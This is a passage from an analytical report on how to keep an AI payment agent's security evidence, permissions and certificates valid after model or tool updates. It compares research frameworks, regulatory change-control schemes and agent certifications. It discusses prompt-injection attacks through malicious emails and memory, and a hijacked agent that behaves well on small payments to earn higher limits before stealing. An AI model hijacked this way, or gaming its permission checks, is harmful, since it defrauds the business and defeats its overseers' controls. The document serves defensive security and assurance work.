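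2. The evidence that passes both tests supports claims, according to rules written for the agent's field of work. Without E1, A has no support for its claim that fewer than 7% of injection attempts succeed.
3. A policy converts the supported claims into current permissions, such as which actions the agent may take, up to what value, and with whose approval. These permissions can't exceed a ceiling fixed by the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts.
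4. If the permissions change, a version number called the epoch goes up by one. If they stay the same, so does the epoch.
5. Each approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved. Just before the action takes effect, a gate outside the agent compares that number with the current epoch and refuses the action if they differ.

In symbols, steps 1 to 3 are

permissions = F(ceiling, current state, eligible evidence, supported claims, policy), with permissions ≤ ceiling

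The current state is in the formula because a policy can also depend on it directly, without any change in the evidence.

Shajari illustrates the epoch with a trading agent. The system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before a worker process submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. If the worker treated the queued order as still approved, it would submit the order under permissions that no longer exist. ACCA's gate rejects the order, which then needs a completely new approval under epoch 42. Nobody edited the policy, so a system that cancels approvals only after policy edits would have let the order through.

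Separating validity from applicability can save A from repeating a test. The Evidence Validity Register would mark E1 as invalid after a major model update. Under ACCA, E1 only stops applying, so it counts again if A returns to the old model and nothing else has changed.

The epoch changes only when the agent's general permissions change. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer clears an $8,000 order and then withdraws the clearance. The agent's limit is still $10,000, so the epoch doesn't change. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

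### What the prototype tested

Shajari built ACCA into AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and reports 48 scenario tests with a simulated broker. In the main scenario, the ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed $10,000 as long as the evidence applied.

| What happened in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to trade options, or to make a type of trade that nobody had listed | The system refused before the request reached the broker |
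| A different model replaced the tested one | Permissions narrowed; the paper doesn't give the new limits |
| The market moved outside the conditions of the earlier tests, with the agent unchanged | The order limit fell to $1,000 and the agent lost live trading; both recovered when the market did |
| The same evidence stopped applying under two different policies | One policy allowed $1,000 and no live trading; the other allowed $5,000 and kept live trading |
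| Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Permissions and epoch stayed the same |
| The agent used an approval from epoch 1 during epoch 2 | The gate refused, and the broker received no calls |

The order in the last row went straight to the gate, so the test did not include the queue from the example with epochs 41 and 42.

These tests show that the software follows its own rules. Shajari designed the framework, wrote the software and chose the scenarios. Shajari also has patent applications pending in this area. The tests fed each change directly to the mechanism, so they don't measure how long a real system would take to detect one.

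A simulated broker is also easier to protect than a real bank. The prototype controls both the gate and the broker, but a bank can accept a payment between the gate's check and a change of epoch. Shajari acknowledges that a later epoch can't undo a payment the bank has already accepted. To rule out such payments, the bank would have to check the epoch itself, or A would have to make the check and the payment one indivisible step.

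### A ceiling that the agent can't raise

ACCA can also widen permissions when new evidence arrives, which raises the question of who may supply that evidence. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this question for agents that change while they hold a user's permission to act, which the paper calls a grant. From the start, a grant sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under it and lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid. The paper sorts these changes into six classes, shown here with examples from the invoice agent.

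| Class of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The provider replaces the model, or the vendor edits the system prompt | Test the agent again; continue only if the grant covers this kind of change |
| Capability | The agent gets a new payment tool | Recalculate permissions, then narrow them or request a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent passes part of its work to a second agent | Give the second agent only what its task needs |
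| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting payments to sending them | Use separate permissions for each phase |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's email enters memory and guides later payments | Track where the text came from; review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Someone weakens the approval rule or the logging | Refuse to continue; allow such changes only by a route the agent can't use |

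The classes overlap, and a change doesn't automatically end the grant. But if a change isn't on the list, the system suspends the grant before the next protected action, even one well below the ceiling. The fourth class is easy to miss because the model, harness and tools can all stay the same. Leong's attack on GPT-5.4, for example, began to succeed only after the user's request changed from drafting an email to sending one.

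Below the ceiling, permissions may narrow at any time but widen only if specified evidence supports it. If P is the current set of permissions and B is the ceiling, then for each permitted action

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B

Zhang and Zhang prove that no sequence of changes can take the agent beyond the ceiling. The proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action, and that the monitor's interpretation of each request covers everything the action will do. The second assumption fails if A's monitor classifies a call to the supplier lookup as harmless after the operator has added instant refunds.

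The ceiling needs to be independent of the agent's performance because an agent can often produce evidence of good performance itself. Suppose A raises the agent's limit from $150 to $5,000 after 100 payments without a complaint. An attacker who has hijacked the agent can let it pay 100 small invoices correctly, then use the higher limit to steal. The limit A could guarantee against this attacker was therefore $5,000 from the start, even while the agent's limit was $150.

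Zhang and Zhang allow such evidence to adjust permissions below the ceiling, where it can reduce losses from ordinary mistakes. To claim a security limit lower than the ceiling, A needs a condition that the agent can't meet by itself, such as a person's signature or a test run by an independent evaluator. E1 would qualify if A's testers ran it and the agent couldn't alter the results.

They also warn that permissions tend to expand over time, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the system to revoke them. They propose withdrawing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces exposure to ordinary mistakes but doesn't lower the security limit, since a hijacked agent could earn the permissions again in the same way.

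### Recomputing a status from stored evidence

Sometimes A doesn't need new tests to tell whether its evidence supports a changed claim. Suppose the insurer lowers the highest attack success rate it will accept from 7% to 5%. The upper end of E1's interval is 6.4%, so E1 supported the old claim but doesn't support the new one.

Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, automate this kind of recalculation with a design they call the Policy–Evidence–Execution Separation Pattern. The evidence records what happened and under which configuration. The policy sets the thresholds, the mandatory checks and the consequences of each result. A fixed program applies the policy to the evidence that matches the current configuration and publishes one of four statuses: pass, pass with exceptions, fail, or inconclusive.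 If any required evidence is missing, the status is inconclusive, however good the other scores are.

A test of the design used RepoAudit, an agent that searches software for bugs and can influence whether a change to the code goes ahead. The stored evidence came from 80 runs, 40 with each of two OpenAI models. Applying a stricter policy to the same evidence changed the status from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". After a change of model, the program withdrew the old model's evidence and reported "inconclusive". The policy then determines whether to hold the code change or let it through as a recorded exception.

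Recalculation for a single deployment context took at most 1.1 milliseconds. For 1,000 contexts, with one worker process, it took at most 1.62 seconds in 30 repetitions, within the 5-second limit that Lupo and colleagues had set beforehand. The 1,000 contexts were copies of one frozen set of evidence on one computer, and the times exclude the bug searches and calls to the models.

This is fast enough for a software pipeline that makes many decisions an hour, but the program would run just as fast on bad evidence. Lupo and colleagues didn't measure how accurately RepoAudit finds bugs, and they note that their program can't correct a wrong benchmark label or an unsupported finding. A program using the faulty labels that Ahmed and Abbas found in their own experiment would have published a wrong status within milliseconds.

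Recalculation would also save A almost no time after a model update. Of the 39 hours in A's gap, six pass before anyone notices the change, and A spends the other 33 repeating E1.

### The overnight update

Between 2 am and 8 am, the payment limit is $5,000 under every design, because nobody has told the system that the model changed. If A's software compared the model version in each response with the tested version, it could react within seconds, but only if the provider reports the version accurately. The table shows what each design does from 8 am until E1 is finished.

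| Design | What A decided in advance | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing | No payments |
| Continue until a deadline | The deadline | $5,000, then no payments after the deadline |
| Fallback | To keep the old version available | $5,000, with the old model |
| ACCA | The interim rules above | $150, or $1,000 with approval |
| Zhang and Zhang, update not on the list | To exclude untested models | No payments until A issues a new grant |
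| Zhang and Zhang, update on the list | To accept new versions from this provider | $5,000 |
| Lupo and colleagues | To hold payments or make an exception | No payments, or $5,000 |

The designs by Shajari, by Zhang and Zhang, and by Lupo and colleagues all let A set the limit. They ensure that A's decision takes effect and that an old test result doesn't keep supporting the $5,000 limit by default.

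Payments already in progress need a decision too. Suppose an approver accepted a $4,000 payment on Monday afternoon and it is waiting for the bank's 9 am run. Under ACCA, the narrower limits start a new epoch at 8 am, so the payment server refuses the payment, which then has to wait for E1. Zabolotnii's design has a similar rule: an approval lapses if a relevant component changes before the action happens. Refusing the payment may be too cautious, because the old model proposed it and E1 described that model. ACCA can't exempt the payment, because the prototype keeps one epoch for all of an agent's permissions. A payment that reached the bank at 7:30 has already gone through.

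If the new model does about as well as the old one on E1, the claim has support again and ACCA restores the $5,000 limit under another new epoch. If 30 of the 200 emails succeed, the interim limits stay in place until A improves its controls or the principal accepts the higher risk.

### Changes that nobody recorded

ACCA follows only declared dependencies. If A hasn't recorded that E1 depends on the description of the supplier lookup, rewriting that description will have no effect on E1's status in ACCA. Leong's results with unused tools show that such a dependency is easy to miss. Shajari doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and the tests used only dependencies already in the trading profile.

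A strict rule can still miss many faults. In Zabolotnii's results, the mandatory checks let through 35 of the 79 faults planted in 124 further cases, which a model from another company wrote without seeing the checks. The tuned risk score let through the same number. The system had no detector for those faults, so the decision rule didn't cause the misses. All the cases were synthetic, so the proportion is weak evidence of how many faults would be missed in real deployments.

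### The cost of frequent narrowing

Suppose that changes affecting E1 arrive at random, every ten days on average, and each requires a two-day retest. The agent has its full permissions only when no change has arrived in the past two days, which is e^(−2/10), or 82%, of the time. If changes arrive every two days on average, the figure falls to 37%. Shortening the retest to one day would raise it to 61%, so A would gain much more from a quicker injection test than from quicker recalculation.

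An attacker could also cause the narrowing deliberately, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. Someone who can't steal from A might still send enough suspicious emails to trigger its alarms every morning and stop it from paying suppliers. Possible defences include requiring a second source of evidence before acting on an ambiguous alarm, and waiting before restoring permissions so that they don't keep switching on and off. Shajari hasn't tested either defence or measured how much legitimate work ACCA would interrupt.

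Lost service creates pressure to loosen the rules. After several updates turn out to be harmless, finance staff with overdue invoices will want a higher interim limit. In ACCA, raising it takes one edit to the policy. Such an edit can have a large effect, since one of the prototype's two policies allowed orders five times as large as the other with the same missing evidence. In Lupo and colleagues' design, the recorded exception could become routine. Zhang and Zhang's fixed ceiling prevents the worst outcome, but A still has to choose the ceiling, and they acknowledge that a high one offers little protection while a low one interrupts useful work. A could set its interim limits before any update arrives and require the insurer's agreement to raise them. It could also count its exceptions, since making one after every update would mean that A was in practice continuing as before.

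None of these papers reports a trial in a working business. Zhang and Zhang present only a formal model, and suggest that a first experiment should count how often harmless changes suspend a grant and how often users have to authorise the agent again. Shajari says a fair test of ACCA would compare it with a well-built alternative in which developers list by hand which changes cancel which permissions. For Company A, that alternative might be a single rule that lowers the payment limit to $150 whenever the model's version changes. Nobody has shown that ACCA would protect A better than that rule, although a company with hundreds of agents and thousands of test results would find such rules much harder to maintain.

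## How do other industries keep an approval valid when the product changes?

Interim limits can protect Company A for a few days, but if the provider updates its model every two months, A and its insurer also need a standing rule for when the insurer's approval covers a new version. Regulators of other products already have such rules. Governments certify the security of IT products under the Common Criteria, an international standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices that contain AI. UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to vehicles, and the US programme FedRAMP authorises cloud services for federal agencies.

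| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides | Tests after the change | What the approval then covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A change to a certified product or the way it is developed | The certification authority, using the developer's analysis | Minor: the developer's own. Major: an independent evaluator's | Minor: the old certificate also covers the new version. Major: a new certificate |
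| FDA change plan | A change that would otherwise need a new application | The FDA, in advance; the manufacturer then follows the plan | The tests in the plan | The changed device, if it passes |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update to the software of an approved vehicle type | The manufacturer first, then the approval authority if the update affects the approval | Those of the vehicle regulations affected | Vehicles whose software matches the updated approval |
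| FedRAMP's 2025 rules | A significant change to an authorised service | The provider classifies the change | Depends on the class | The changed service, unless its overall impact level changes |

### Common Criteria: analysing the change

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) allowed later versions to be covered either by maintaining the certificate or by evaluating the product again. A newer edition replaced it in February 2024. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, based its own *Assurance Continuity* (2025) on that edition and kept both routes.

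The developer first lists every change since the certified version. It then reviews the evidence behind the certificate, such as design documents, test records and the vulnerability analysis, to identify what each change affects. After updating that evidence and testing the new version, it submits an impact analysis report to the certification authority.

If the authority agrees that the changes are minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a short report. An independent evaluator gets involved only if the developer has changed its development procedures, and then checks only those. If the authority considers a change major, an independent evaluator examines the new version, reusing earlier results for the parts that haven't changed.

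In one official example, the hardware underneath a certified program changes. This change is probably minor if the interface between the hardware and the program stays the same, and major if it doesn't. CCDB recognises that a change to a very small part can have far-reaching effects, so the size of a change doesn't determine whether it is minor or major. There is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, and a bug fix can be either. For smart cards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) gives practical examples of both.

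Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, tells developers to check the total difference from the originally certified version as well as the latest change. Srivastava's register leaves this problem to each organisation.

A product's sponsor can ask for a re-assessment to find out whether the unchanged product resists attacks discovered since its certification, because maintenance doesn't show this. The evaluator updates the vulnerability analysis and repeats penetration tests where necessary. If the product does worse than before and the sponsor keeps the report private, the authority archives the certificate. If the sponsor publishes the report, the certificate keeps its existing validity, but buyers can see the lower level of resistance.

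### The FDA: agreeing on the tests in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes an alternative in which the manufacturer includes a plan for future changes in its original application. The plan covers the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and released, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

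The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers plan only a small number of specific changes, each linked to a test with a pass mark fixed in advance. The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, so a series of small losses can't go unnoticed. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. It may repeat the test only if an analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the planned change.

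In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity doesn't fall below the original device's by more than a non-inferiority margin. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go into use without a new application. In another version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to offer that function, because the plan doesn't include a test of predictions.

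The manufacturer also has to follow the agreed method. In a second example, about ventilator settings, the plan includes the change, but the manufacturer needs a new application because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one it had specified.

### Vehicles and cloud services

Vehicle authorities approve a type of vehicle, and the approval covers every vehicle built to that type. A software update could change cars already on the road so that they no longer match the approved type. UN Regulation 156 therefore requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates, which the authority certifies for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any of the vehicle's approved systems.

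The regulation also defines an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a particular approval. The X stands for the number of the vehicle regulation. R157SWIN, for example, identifies the software for an automated lane-keeping system approved under UN Regulation 157. The manufacturer records which software versions each identifier covers and must change the identifier when an update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the identifier through the vehicle's diagnostic port.

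Unlike a hash, an RXSWIN can stay the same after an update that doesn't affect the approval. This makes it more useful to an inspector, but it depends on someone's judgement of what the update affects.

FedRAMP used to require the customer agency's authorising official to approve a significant change before the provider made it. In 2025 it introduced rules that rely mostly on notification. Providers make routine changes, such as ordinary patches, without a special notice. They report "adaptive" changes within ten business days of finishing them. For "transformative" changes, such as a new AI capability that uses federal data in a new way, they give at least 30 business days' notice before starting. A change in the whole service's impact level needs a new assessment.

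This approach avoids waiting for approval, but a customer may learn of an adaptive change only after using the new version for two weeks. That would be too late for Company A if the change made its agent easier to hijack.

There is much less evidence about how well these schemes work than about what they require. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024) describes maintenance as a way to avoid "detailed and costly re-evaluation", which suggests why developers want it but doesn't show how much they save. The FDA's examples are hypothetical, so they can't show how often a change that passed its planned tests later caused harm. For agents, the rate at which authorities wrongly called a change minor would be more important, but the rules can't be used to calculate that rate.

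### Which assumptions fail for agents

These schemes rely on the company holding the approval to control the product's changes, or at least to know about them in advance. The FDA expects a manufacturer to explain how it will retrain its model and with what data. Company A can't, because the provider trains the model. The provider could write a plan for its own model, but it knows nothing about A's invoices or approvers. A could write a plan only for accepting or rejecting what the provider delivers.

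The schemes also assume that someone knows which version is running. A vehicle manufacturer can keep a reliable register because it builds and distributes the software. But A has only the model name that the provider reports, so an identifier for A's whole agent would stay the same if the provider updated the model without changing that name. Providers could take on a duty like the one in Regulation 156 and change a public identifier whenever an update might affect customers' security tests, but A would still have to trust them to do it.

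The third assumption is that an expert can judge a change's effect from its description. Common Criteria, Regulation 156 and FedRAMP all start with this judgement. It works for E2, A's test of the payment limit, because an engineer can see whether an update touches the payment server. It works badly for E1, the injection test, because an impact analysis would probably class the removal of an unused tool as minor, even though Leong found that this could change an agent's behaviour.

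The FDA's plans depend less on this assumption, because the manufacturer tests every planned change, however harmless it looks. But attackers adapt to an agent's defences, while patients don't try to defeat an alarm, so a similar plan for agents would need to add something like the re-assessments in Common Criteria, which consider new attacks even if the product hasn't changed.

A could therefore use different schemes for different evidence. An impact analysis suits E2 and the log audit, E3, since both depend on software that engineers can inspect. A predetermined plan suits E1 and the approval test, E4.

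### A change plan for the invoice agent

The table is a draft of such a plan for one kind of change, a new model version. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the plan.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Covered change | A new snapshot in the same model series from the current provider, with the other four components held as constant as possible |
| Changes not covered | A new model behind an alias; a different provider; new built-in tools, such as web search |
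| Injection test | The same 500 malicious emails sent to the old and new versions, including attacks that work through the agent's memory |
| Pass margin | The 90% interval for the increase in attack success rate ends below two percentage points |
| Ceiling | At most 23 of the 500 emails succeed on the new version |
| Adaptive test | Two outside testers each spend 20 hours attacking each version; the new version fails if they achieve a harmful goal on it that they couldn't achieve on the old one |
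| Ordinary work | Both versions process 200 genuine invoices; the 90% interval for any fall in the share paid correctly ends below five points |
| Human approval | Approvers stop at least 30 of 40 planted errors in requests written by the new model |
| Enforced controls | A confirms that the payment server and its settings are unchanged, without repeating E2 |
| Fallback | The old snapshot stays in use until the new one passes. If the provider withdraws it first, the agent pays up to $150 automatically and up to $1,000 with approval, under a cap on the total |
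| Decision | The insurer approves the plan once; A runs the tests and sends the insurer the full logs |

A margin of two percentage points needs a larger test than E1. If the two versions are equally secure but produce different outcomes on about 3% of the emails, the new version has slightly more than an 80% chance of passing a test of 500 emails.

Suppose 15 emails succeed on the old version and 17 on the new, including seven that succeed only on the old and nine only on the new. The measured increase is 0.4 points and the upper end of the interval is about 1.7, so the new version passes. If instead 22 succeed on the new version, with six succeeding only on the old and 13 only on the new, the upper end is about 2.8 and the new version fails.

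The ceiling stops small losses from adding up over several updates. The FDA's solution is to compare every version with the original device, but A may be unable to do this once the provider has retired the original model. With at most 23 successes in 500, the 95% interval for the new version's rate ends below 7%, the limit in A's current security claim.

The plan must also forbid repeating a test until the model passes. An update exactly two points worse would have about a 5% chance of passing in one attempt, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. A could allow a repeat if the logs show a fault in the test and the insurer agrees.

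The approval test is the weakest part because approvers who catch only 70% of errors on average would still have about a 31% chance of stopping at least 30 of the 40 planted errors. Planting more errors would make the test more precise, but approvers would also learn to expect them.

Each update would require 1,000 malicious emails, 400 runs on genuine invoices, 40 planted errors and 80 hours of outside testing. With six updates a year, outside testing alone would take 480 hours. A company with one small agent might reasonably skip some updates, as long as the provider keeps the old snapshot available.

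A also has to buy the model under a name that always refers to the same version. Otherwise, as in the overnight update, A couldn't test a new version before using it and would have to start from the fallback limits after each change it noticed.

### Would the plan certify the paperwork?

The best reason to borrow from these schemes is that A and the insurer would agree on the margin before either knew whether the new model would pass. After an update, the engineers who recommended the new model may be reluctant to reject it. A plan also lets the insurer influence the tests without reviewing every update.

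The opposing argument is that companies would keep valid approvals while their agents' behaviour changed. This can happen under the Common Criteria rules. At EAL1, the lowest level of evaluation, CCDB gives a change to the source code as an example of a minor change, because it doesn't affect the documents behind the certificate. The developer is still expected to test the new code. The classification is consistent because the evidence at that level never included the source code, but a buyer might reasonably expect a security certificate to depend more on what the program does.

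An approval of A's update procedure could have the same fault. A might record every version, complete every analysis on time and still deploy a model that follows twice as many malicious instructions. This objection is strong against any scheme that relies on classifying changes to a model or its inputs, but weaker against the draft plan, which requires live attacks on every new version.

Live tests can still miss changed behaviour if they use the wrong tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 resisted Leong's memory attack until the user supplied the content and asked it to send the email, so it would have passed a plan that tested only drafting. A therefore needs to update the test tasks when its staff start using the agent differently, and the insurer should treat that update as a change to the plan that needs the insurer's agreement.

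Mirto and colleagues see a similar gap in medical devices, where official documents set expectations for evidence over a product's lifetime but the engineering methods for meeting them remain fragmented. The draft has the same weakness. It specifies a procedure and a margin, but its value depends on how well 500 emails and 80 hours of testing represent real attacks.

The draft's fallback is to keep the old model until the new one passes. This is sensible if the old model is still secure, but the fallback also needs an exception. If attackers have just found a reliable way to hijack the old model, and the provider has released the new one to stop them, waiting for the full set of tests would leave A exposed. In that case, A should impose the $150 and $1,000 limits at once, whichever model it runs, and test the new version against the known attack first.

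## What do agent certificates and AI rules require after a change?

Company A and its insurer can write their own change plan, but a customer who wants reassurance about A's agent is more likely to ask for a certificate. Several organisations offer certificates, accreditations or audit guidelines for AI, and governments have published rules and guidance. Each one's value to A after an update depends on what it covers, which versions it names, which changes require a new test, and how often tests recur even without a change. The insurer also wants to know whether it can compare two agents that have both passed.

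### AIUC-1: testing by the calendar

AIUC-1 comes closest to A's problem because it certifies an agent, not only a model or a company. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. AIUC reproduces the standard's 15 July release in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities. AIUC-accredited auditors check the controls of the company seeking certification. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

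Fin, a vendor that holds the certificate, says on its *AIUC-1 Certification* page that certification takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, as long as technical tests take place at least every three months.

A's four pieces of evidence fit the standard fairly well. Outside experts must test the agent's tool calls, including unauthorised actions, at least every three months, and adversarial tests such as prompt injection should also be quarterly. E1 is a test of this kind. The measures a company "should" have include transaction caps (E2) and logs of tool calls (E3). Human approval of sensitive actions (E4) is optional (a "may"), so a certificate doesn't show that anyone checks A's larger payments.

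When an agent changes, the standard relies mainly on the company. Under requirement E004, the company documents which changes need formal approval and names someone to approve each kind. Under C002, it tests those changes internally before deployment. None of the requirements makes the outside tests due sooner because the agent has changed.

E004 gives examples of changes that need approval. In its submission to the FSB, AIUC proposes a longer list of "material changes" after which a financial institution should reassess an AI system. The table applies both lists to Company A.

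| Change at Company A | Examples in AIUC-1 (E004) | AIUC's proposal to the FSB |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses a different model | Listed | Listed |
| The provider updates the model behind an alias | Unclear, since A selected nothing | Listed |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt | Listed if material | Listed |
| The PDF reader starts extracting hidden text | Not listed | Listed, as a change to a tool |
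| A raises the payment limit | Unclear; it may count as a guardrail | Listed, as transaction authority |
| Attackers find a new method | Not listed | Listed, as a change in the threat environment |

E004 also covers other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% rise or fall in evaluation performance. A company can only detect such an effect by testing after the change, so the clause helps companies that already test after every change.

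The 10% figure is also ambiguous. If A measures the share of attacks its agent resists (97% in E1), a drop of ten percentage points means attack success has risen from 3% to 13%. If A measures the attack success rate, a relative rise of 10% takes it from 3% to 3.3%, and A would need more than 50,000 emails per version for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

Quarterly tests can also miss whole versions. If the provider updates its model every two months, A uses six versions in a year, and four outside tests cover at most four of them. A's own engineers would have to test the rest.

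AIUC's proposal to the FSB defines a material change partly as one "reasonably capable of altering" an earlier validation or assurance conclusion. This is better than a definition based on the size of the edit. But Leong's results with unused tools suggest that it would make almost any change to what A's model reads material to E1. AIUC prefers targeted reassessment to a full one where the institution can demonstrate which parts a change leaves unaffected. In A's case, the institution can demonstrate this for the payment server but not for the model's response to a malicious email.

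### Who defines the agent, and who tests it

Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes AIUC-1 as an evaluation of specific agent deployments. The vendor's choice of scope determines how specific the evaluation is. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and deployment context to include. Company B might get a certificate that covers reading and paying invoices but leaves out the tool that edits supplier records, which an attacker could use to redirect a payment.

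The standard doesn't require a company to list the version of every component. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because a vague description usually means the certificate doesn't cover what the buyer will use. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The main criticism concerns AIUC's incentives, because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Vendors also choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business.

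AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, which gives it a reason to test them properly. This argument is reasonable for an insurer that carries the risk itself, but much weaker if another company underwrites the policies and AIUC earns a commission. It doesn't apply when a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance. Fees also arrive years before some of the losses. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

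*AIUC-1 Explained*, a page by Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, reports that more than 100 security executives contributed to AIUC's standard. Their involvement gives the standard some credibility with buyers but doesn't settle who should run the tests.

The standard doesn't require AIUC to run the same attacks on every certified agent and grade them in the same way, although having one tester makes this possible and could make comparisons easier. Each company writes its own list of risks for its industry and deployment, and that list determines the scope and methods of the outside tests. The standard also changes. In early 2026, for example, AIUC merged a separate requirement on approving changes into E004. Even if A and B both hold certificates, the insurer still needs the test reports, the scope of each, and the release of the standard that applied.

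### A certified gateway with uncertified agents behind it

FIOR, a British company, sells a gateway that sits between agents and the systems they use and blocks any action outside the customer's rules. In November 2026, it announced the result of an independent assessment of version 26.2 of the gateway. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that NCC Group, a security testing company, examined 72 claims using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The assessors found no unmet claims and had one doubt, which was whether people with disabilities can install, use and maintain the product securely.

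The assessment covers the gateway, not the agents behind it, and is not formally a certification. If A put its agent behind version 26.2 and the provider then replaced the model, the result would still hold for the gateway, but it would give A no evidence of how the new model responds to malicious emails.

The result doesn't replace E2 either. The assessors tested whether the gateway can protect itself from common attacks, not whether every security function works as FIOR advertises. A would still have to send payments above $5,000 through its own installation to check that the gateway blocks them.

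Under the scheme, the findings apply only to version 26.2, and later releases need reassessment. Buyers know exactly what the result covers, but a customer who ran only assessed versions would have to wait for a reassessment before installing a security fix. FIOR's founder said that the assessment of version 26.2 took under six months. Under Common Criteria, the wait is shorter for minor updates because they usually don't need an independent evaluator.

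A version number also leaves slight doubt about whether the released software is the software NCC Group examined. The assessors' report is dated 9 November, three days before FIOR released version 26.2. A customer would need a hash of the assessed build to confirm that the two match.

The gateway identifies each agent by a digital certificate tied to measurements of its hardware. If A's harness runs on A's own server and calls a hosted model, the agent's identity would presumably stay the same when the provider changes the model. The gateway could still stop the agent from exceeding its permissions, but A would need another way to detect the update.

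### Accredited testers and audited procedures

CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry, has launched a standard for companies that test systems built on generative AI. Professional Security reports that a testing company can become accredited by demonstrating its methods and technical ability in an independent assessment.

Hiring an accredited testing company would improve E1's evidence record, which currently lists two of A's own engineers as the testers. The accreditation belongs to the testing company, so it stays valid however often A's agent changes, and A can't use it to decide when to repeat a test. It also wouldn't make A's and B's results comparable, because two competent testers can still choose different emails or define success differently.

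The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent audit at least once a year and further audits after significant changes. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* set the same yearly minimum for companies that build applications on top of models.

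The guidelines don't define a significant change. The auditor examines the model provider's own policy, which should specify triggers such as updates, retraining or a shift in how people use the model. Two providers could therefore both pass even if they retest after quite different changes.

Several of the auditor's checks would help A if it could see the results. The auditor should confirm that the provider documents changes since the previous version, revalidates its controls after significant updates and can trace past audit results and model changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that providers publish little of this information, and customers don't get access to it just because an auditor does.

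An audit also examines only some of the updates. For secure development, the auditor gets a complete list of the models that the provider developed or modified during the period, then checks a representative sample. If the provider skipped the security tests for one of 20 updates and the auditor checks five at random, the auditor has a 25% chance of finding the omission.

One control covers security boundaries for agents. For model providers, the guidelines treat the model's own refusals and output filters as the first line of enforcement. Refusals depend on the model's behaviour, which retraining can change, so the auditor's finding could be out of date months before the next yearly audit.

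ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures. LRQA, a company that issues these certificates, explains in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* that auditors check whether the organisation has put its policies and procedures into practice and has completed a management review and an internal audit. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the certifiers. The general rules for certifiers require them to visit at least once a year and renew the certificate every three years.

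If A replaces its model and follows its own change procedure, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is unaffected. The certificate remains valid even if the new model does badly on E1, as long as A handles the failure as its procedures require. It is useful evidence that A will notice and respond to problems, but it isn't evidence about the agent's attack success rate.

HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, ties testing more directly to change. It requires organisations to perform security assessments, such as red-team tests, before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly modified supporting infrastructure, and at least yearly after that. For A, this would move the test to before the new model starts paying invoices. The requirement doesn't specify whether a retrained version under the same name is a "new model", and it doesn't mention changes to prompts or tools.

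### Government guidance on agents

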